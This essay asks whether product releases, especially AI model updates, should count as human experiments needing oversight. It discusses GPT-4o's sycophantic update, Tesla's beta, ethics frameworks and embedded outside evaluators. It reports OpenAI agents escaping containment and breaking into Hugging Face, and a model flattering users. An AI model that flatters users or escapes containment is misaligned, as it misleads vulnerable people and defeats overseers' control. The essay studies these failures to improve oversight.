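A law that protects people in experiments has to define an experiment, and there are four obvious ways to do it.

The FDA's criterion for devices is whether the firm's purpose is to test safety or effectiveness. This clearly covers Synthes, whose managers recorded that purpose in their minutes. It also excludes ordinary sellers, because a shop that reads its customers' complaints is not trying to establish whether its goods are dangerous. But it could miss the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI compared ratings and patterns of use and had no test for sycophancy, so it could say that it was only measuring what people liked. If purpose were all that mattered, a firm could avoid its duties by not looking for harm.

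A test based on uncertainty about the risk avoids that problem, because it does not depend on what the firm wanted to know. John Danaher, on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), argued for this test by imagining that Steve Jobs had launched a revolutionary cancer drug instead of the iPhone. Society would have insisted on a decade of trials for the drug, yet it accepted the smartphone with almost no scrutiny, although nobody knew what near-universal use would do. Illegal sales of retatrutide are a counterexample to the test. The risks to buyers are largely unknown, but calling the sales an experiment would make the sellers look more respectable than they are. Buyers need the FDA to stop the sales, and an ethics committee would not help them.

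The firm's own label is the easiest criterion to apply. OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview and asked the public to help find its risks, so it would have little ground to object if a regulator treated the release as research. But this criterion would miss the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI neither labeled nor announced. Tesla removed the word "Beta" from its driving software while owners still had to supervise it constantly. If labels brought duties, firms would stop using them, and users would lose the little warning that labels now give.

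Under the intervention criterion, a release is an experiment if it treats people differently in order to compare the results. A regulator doesn't have to guess at motives, because the random assignment is in the software. Facebook's test and Koko's crisis study qualify. Norian doesn't, because Synthes had no comparison group and wanted every patient in the test market to get the cement. The ChatGPT launch doesn't qualify either. The criterion would also cover every test of a button's colour, and it is open to Meyer's objection that people who get an untested version without any comparison are no safer than people in an experiment.

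### The dispute over the word "experiment"

Philosophers of technology have argued about the uncertainty criterion for decades. Martin and Schinzinger described engineering as social experimentation in a 1983 textbook, and van de Poel (2015) develops the idea most fully in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*. He calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience operating it to know its benefits and risks. By this definition, Google Glass was experimental when it appeared, while a bridge of a known design is not.

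On this definition, a technology can be experimental in some respects but not others. Nuclear power had more than fifty years of operating experience when van de Poel wrote, but that is very little for judging waste that must be stored for up to 10,000 years. Similarly, there is plenty of experience with chatbots as homework help, but far less with how years of confiding in one affect a teenager.

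Van de Poel starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, society can still change it but does not know its effects. By the time the effects are clear, people depend on it and change is difficult. Many scholars respond by trying harder to predict the effects. Van de Poel thinks surprises will happen anyway, and he prefers to introduce a technology gradually, watch what it does and adjust.

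#### Sixteen conditions

Martin and Schinzinger wanted informed consent for such experiments. Van de Poel argues that this fails for three reasons. Nobody can identify everyone a new technology will affect. Requiring everyone affected to agree would give each person a veto, however large the benefit to others. And the information a rational person would need may not exist yet. Martin and Schinzinger had suggested that a group with similar interests and exposure could consent on everyone's behalf, but left unclear whether the group must be unanimous.

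He therefore went back to the principles behind consent. He sorted the rules in the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the Common Rule's criteria for approving research under four headings from medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and justice. Rewriting them for technology gave him sixteen conditions.

Seven conditions concern harm. The people introducing a technology should first exhaust other reasonable ways of learning about its risks, then monitor it, be able and willing to stop, contain the risks, and scale up deliberately. They should also avoid locking society into the technology or weakening its capacity to cope with surprises. Two more conditions require a reasonable expectation of social benefit and a clear division of responsibility. In place of individual consent, four conditions require that subjects be informed, that a democratically legitimate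 body approve the experiment, and that subjects be able to influence it and withdraw from it. The last three require that vulnerable people be protected, that hazards and benefits be shared fairly, and that harm be reversible or, failing that, compensated.

OpenAI met some of these conditions with the GPT-4o update by monitoring the release and stopping it within days. But it still had other ways of learning, since it could have tested for sycophancy in a laboratory, and it neither informed its users nor gave vulnerable ones extra protection. Van de Poel says that strong moral reasons can override a condition and that the list is not a checklist. That flexibility is reasonable in philosophy but would make the conditions hard to enforce.

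#### Taylor's wider definition

Linnet Taylor, who studies data governance, makes a similar argument about regulation in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. She writes that keeping software in "continual beta" has made it normal for firms to watch whole populations use their products. Her examples include biometric payment systems that organisations tried out in refugee camps, where probably few people could refuse. She wants authorities to update the legal definition of experimentation to include digital and data-driven testing. She argues that the present definition assumes a bounded activity affecting one visible group, while large online experiments are often invisible to their subjects.

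Taylor is right about visibility, as Facebook's users and the Reddit forum found. But in her example of generative AI, she also counts students who cheat and lawyers who file invented citations as results of the experiment. By that standard, almost any social effect of a new product would be part of an experiment.

#### The objections

Martin Peterson, another philosopher, has disputed van de Poel's idea since 2013. He objects that the word "experiment" is irrelevant, because people want to know whether a technology is ethically acceptable, and calling it an experiment does not help them find out. Van de Poel's reply, *Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments* (2013), begins from this objection. In *What is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?* (2017), Peterson later criticised three possible motives for using the idea. Oxford University Press's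 summary of a chapter in his textbook, *Technology Assessments and Social Experiments*, is milder. According to the summary, whether something is an acceptable experiment might be easier to answer than whether it is acceptable at all, but nobody has formally tested the approach.

Peterson's objection succeeds against anyone who thinks the label "experiment" settles the matter. But a release can be wrong even when the product is acceptable. Most people would probably accept GPT-4o as a product, yet they could object to a release in which the company changed how it treats them without saying so.

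Another objection is that the idea stretches the word "experiment" until it means nothing. Mollen (2025), in *LLMs beyond the lab*, attributes this objection to Karvonen and van Heur, to Huitema and colleagues, and to Hansson. The textbook chapter *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics* supports it by saying that even a new bridge may be experimental to some degree. If everything is an experiment, no regulator can review them all, and firms can reasonably ignore the demand for review. A further objection is that nobody can stand outside the spread of chatbots through schools and offices and end it, as a scientist normally can with an experiment. This applies less to a single release, which one company starts and can withdraw.

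#### Mollen's deliberate research

Mollen sets the dispute aside and studies only deliberate research on language models in real settings, such as a school system trying one out for lesson planning. He accepts that firms and governments need such research, because benchmarks may miss abilities that nobody thought to test and their results may not carry over to ordinary use. But the research often happens outside any ethics rules, which encourages people to move it to wherever the rules are weakest. Examples are Uber's move of its self-driving tests from California to Arizona and the universities' part in the Facebook and Koko studies.

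He also doubts that learning from real use always leads to a repair. Engineers can redesign a toaster after an accident, but they can't simply remove one unwanted behavior from a language model, and a school that rents access to a model can't change it at all. Often the only option is to withdraw the model, which is roughly what OpenAI did in April 2025.

Mollen compares mandatory review with voluntary advice and training, and considers them compatible. Mandatory review gives governments a checkpoint and firms a concrete reason to comply, but it costs money and can reduce ethics to a formality. Voluntary advice and training may produce researchers who care about the people they study, but they do little to protect those people if a firm ignores them. Firms competing to release first have a strong reason to ignore them, so risky tests need mandatory review.

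### A narrower definition

Because the objections to a broad definition are strong, a release should count as an experiment and receive protection only if it meets two conditions. It exposes people to a risk of serious harm that the firm has not resolved, and the firm records what happens to them and uses the record to change the product or decide how widely to release it. The firm's conduct should count for more than its stated aims, as it does when the FDA determines a product's intended use.

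Norian, the Bard catheters, Koko's crisis study and Tesla's beta meet both conditions. The ChatGPT preview does too, because OpenAI was asking the public to find risks the company did not know about. The GPT-4o update also qualifies, even though the user ratings it was partly trained on measured preference, because OpenAI released it to people who were increasingly asking for deeply personal advice. Retatrutide fails the second condition and belongs with illegal sales. Facebook's test probably fails the first. It was still research in the ordinary sense, but a full review would have been excessive.

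A firm could try to avoid the rule by keeping no records, but that would hinder an AI company, whose improvements depend partly on them. The escaped agents are a harder problem because OpenAI was recording their behaviour but had not released anything to Hugging Face. Those incidents are failures of containment, which a rule about releases will not prevent.

Somebody also has to decide which risks are serious, a difficulty that deterred the agencies revising the Common Rule. The method in the device rules takes less work, because the company assesses the risk first and a board only checks that assessment. It would also help to have a short list of changes that trigger review, such as changes to how a chatbot answers people in distress or to software that controls a vehicle, and most A/B tests would never reach the board.

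### What five remedies would have changed

OpenAI's GPT-4o update and Tesla's beta are good tests of the possible remedies. OpenAI sent the update to people who could have consented but did not know about it. Tesla's drivers had consented to the beta, but other people on the road had not.

Ethics review would probably have helped in both cases. A board reviewing OpenAI's plan would have asked how the company would notice if the update harmed somebody in crisis, and would have learned that there was no sycophancy test. Staff had already discussed sycophancy, so the board would only have had to insist on a test. Tesla would have had to show how it planned to catch cars that rolled through stop signs. But a board reviews plans, not software, so it could have missed faults that neither it nor the company had thought of. Even a fast board might need two weeks, and delaying a fix for a known danger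 could leave people at risk, so urgent safety fixes should go ahead and be reviewed afterwards.

An opt-in phase would have made more difference at OpenAI than at Tesla. Volunteers for the GPT-4o update would have known that the chatbot's personality was new and might have been more suspicious of its praise. But they would also have been the users who least resembled those most at risk. Tesla's beta was already opt-in, and its frank warning to drivers did not protect pedestrians.

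Both companies released in stages, but neither is known to have had a published rule for stopping. A rule based on ratings would have let OpenAI's update through, because its small test looked favourable. A rule based on injuries would not have been triggered at Tesla, because the company knew of no injuries linked to the faults behind its 2023 recall. A useful rule defines the harm in advance and is based on its early signs, such as rolled stop signs or, in a sample of long conversations, agreement with a user's plainly false beliefs. An outsider should hold a copy, because a firm under commercial pressure can easily decide that its own threshold was too strict.

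A ban on promoting unproven uses would have made almost no difference to the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI did not advertise and which reached existing customers automatically. It would have changed Tesla's business, because the company could not have sold unfinished software as Full Self-Driving until it had shown that the name was accurate. The ban is the strongest incentive to finish testing, but it is also the most expensive remedy for firms. A small company without investors might never finish a test it could not charge for. Allowing firms to recover their costs, as sponsors of medical device trials may, would reduce this burden.

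Ordinary product liability does not delay releases or require anyone to define an experiment. It is also the only one of the five that compensates a bystander's family. A car is plainly a product, so the family of someone killed by a Tesla does not face the argument OpenAI is making, that ChatGPT is a service. But the family must still show what the software was doing before the crash, and the company holds the best records. The GPT-4o update lasted at most five days, and it would be nearly impossible to prove that those days, rather than the months of conversation before them, caused a particular harm. Liability is therefore a backstop for the worst and clearest cases, and it makes firms careful only about harms that somebody can trace.

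A staged release with stopping rules that an outsider controls gives the most protection for the least delay. Ethics review should cover the smaller number of changes on the trigger list. The promotion ban is worth its drawbacks where a misleading product name can lead to someone's death, as with driving.

### Asking hundreds of millions of people

Consent looks impossible if a firm has to ask everyone. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If each had spent one minute reading a consent form for the GPT-4o update, the total would have been more than eight million hours. Kane (2026), in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, points out that most people do not read such notices, and that refusing to use a technology can mean losing touch with one's community.

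But a firm needs consent only from the people in the test. Suppose an update seriously harms one user in 100,000. A test on 300,000 volunteers would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one such case, and that many people were only 0.06 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users. The volunteers could read a consent page written for them and leave when they liked. This calculation somewhat overstates how well the method would work, since a single case might look like an ordinary misfortune unless the firm compared the group with similar users on the old version. The test would also take longer than a few days if the harm came from weeks of conversation.

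The volunteers' consent does not cover the people exposed when the release widens, or bystanders at any stage. The realistic substitute for their consent is representation, as in van de Poel's condition that a democratically legitimate body approve the experiment. California's DMV already does this for driverless cars. AI companies have recently started giving outsiders access, and those outsiders could in principle do the same for chatbot users.

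### The evaluators inside AI firms

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators much deeper access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company gave a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, "employee-like access" in October and will let it publish its results. Anthropic also says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

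These arrangements resemble an institutional review board (IRB) in one important way, because people outside the company see its evidence before the public does. They also publish more than an IRB, which normally reports to the institution and not to the public. But companies control some of what is published. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's first assessment under the new access, examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. It discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could still state its main conclusions and say when a redaction mattered.

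Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of one OpenAI pilot in detail:

- Transluce's staff work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December, with access to several models and to selected evaluations that OpenAI uses internally.
- Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access.
- OpenAI may ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff can use.
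- Disputes go to OpenAI's executives and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full report.

The terms don't list the power to delay or stop a release, which is what makes an IRB matter. The rule on internal models is also awkward, because an update is an internal model until its release. If Transluce had found a problem like GPT-4o's sycophancy before the update went out, it could have told OpenAI and the committee but not the users.

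Critics have focused on access. Sam Altman promised evaluators access like an employee's, but Transluce says its pilot does not provide that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI chose credible partners and deserves credit for acting voluntarily, but fell short of Altman's pledge.

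For users, what outside evaluators study matters more than how much access they have. The Common Rule's criteria for approving research, as van de Poel sets them out, include minimising risk, a favourable balance of risk and benefit, fair selection of subjects, informed consent, monitoring, privacy and protection of the vulnerable. Most of these criteria are about the people in the study. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six staff who will spend four months on four topics, all concerning whether models undermine attempts to control them and whether anyone would notice. This work is valuable and might help prevent another Hugging Face incident, but it doesn't examine how ChatGPT affects lonely people. Transluce comes closer, because the evaluations it will review cover deception and manipulation. A reviewer in its position in early 2025 might well have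 noticed that OpenAI had no test for sycophancy.

The government's plan does not fill the gap. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, but its commitments are voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). In December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors and set up internal safety teams by the end of the year. They are to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and aim to convene an independent board committee by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), so a company could release several models before its first audit is complete.

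None of the evaluators announced so far appears to have the job of representing users. An IRB must include at least one non-scientist and one member with no other tie to the institution, so that someone on the board thinks like a possible subject. An AI firm could copy that rule without slowing releases if it added a few ordinary users, and perhaps a parent or a crisis counsellor, to the group that sees the evaluators' findings. The power to delay a release would have to come from law, because a company that grants it voluntarily can take it back. President Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), and he could give one seat to someone who represents users.
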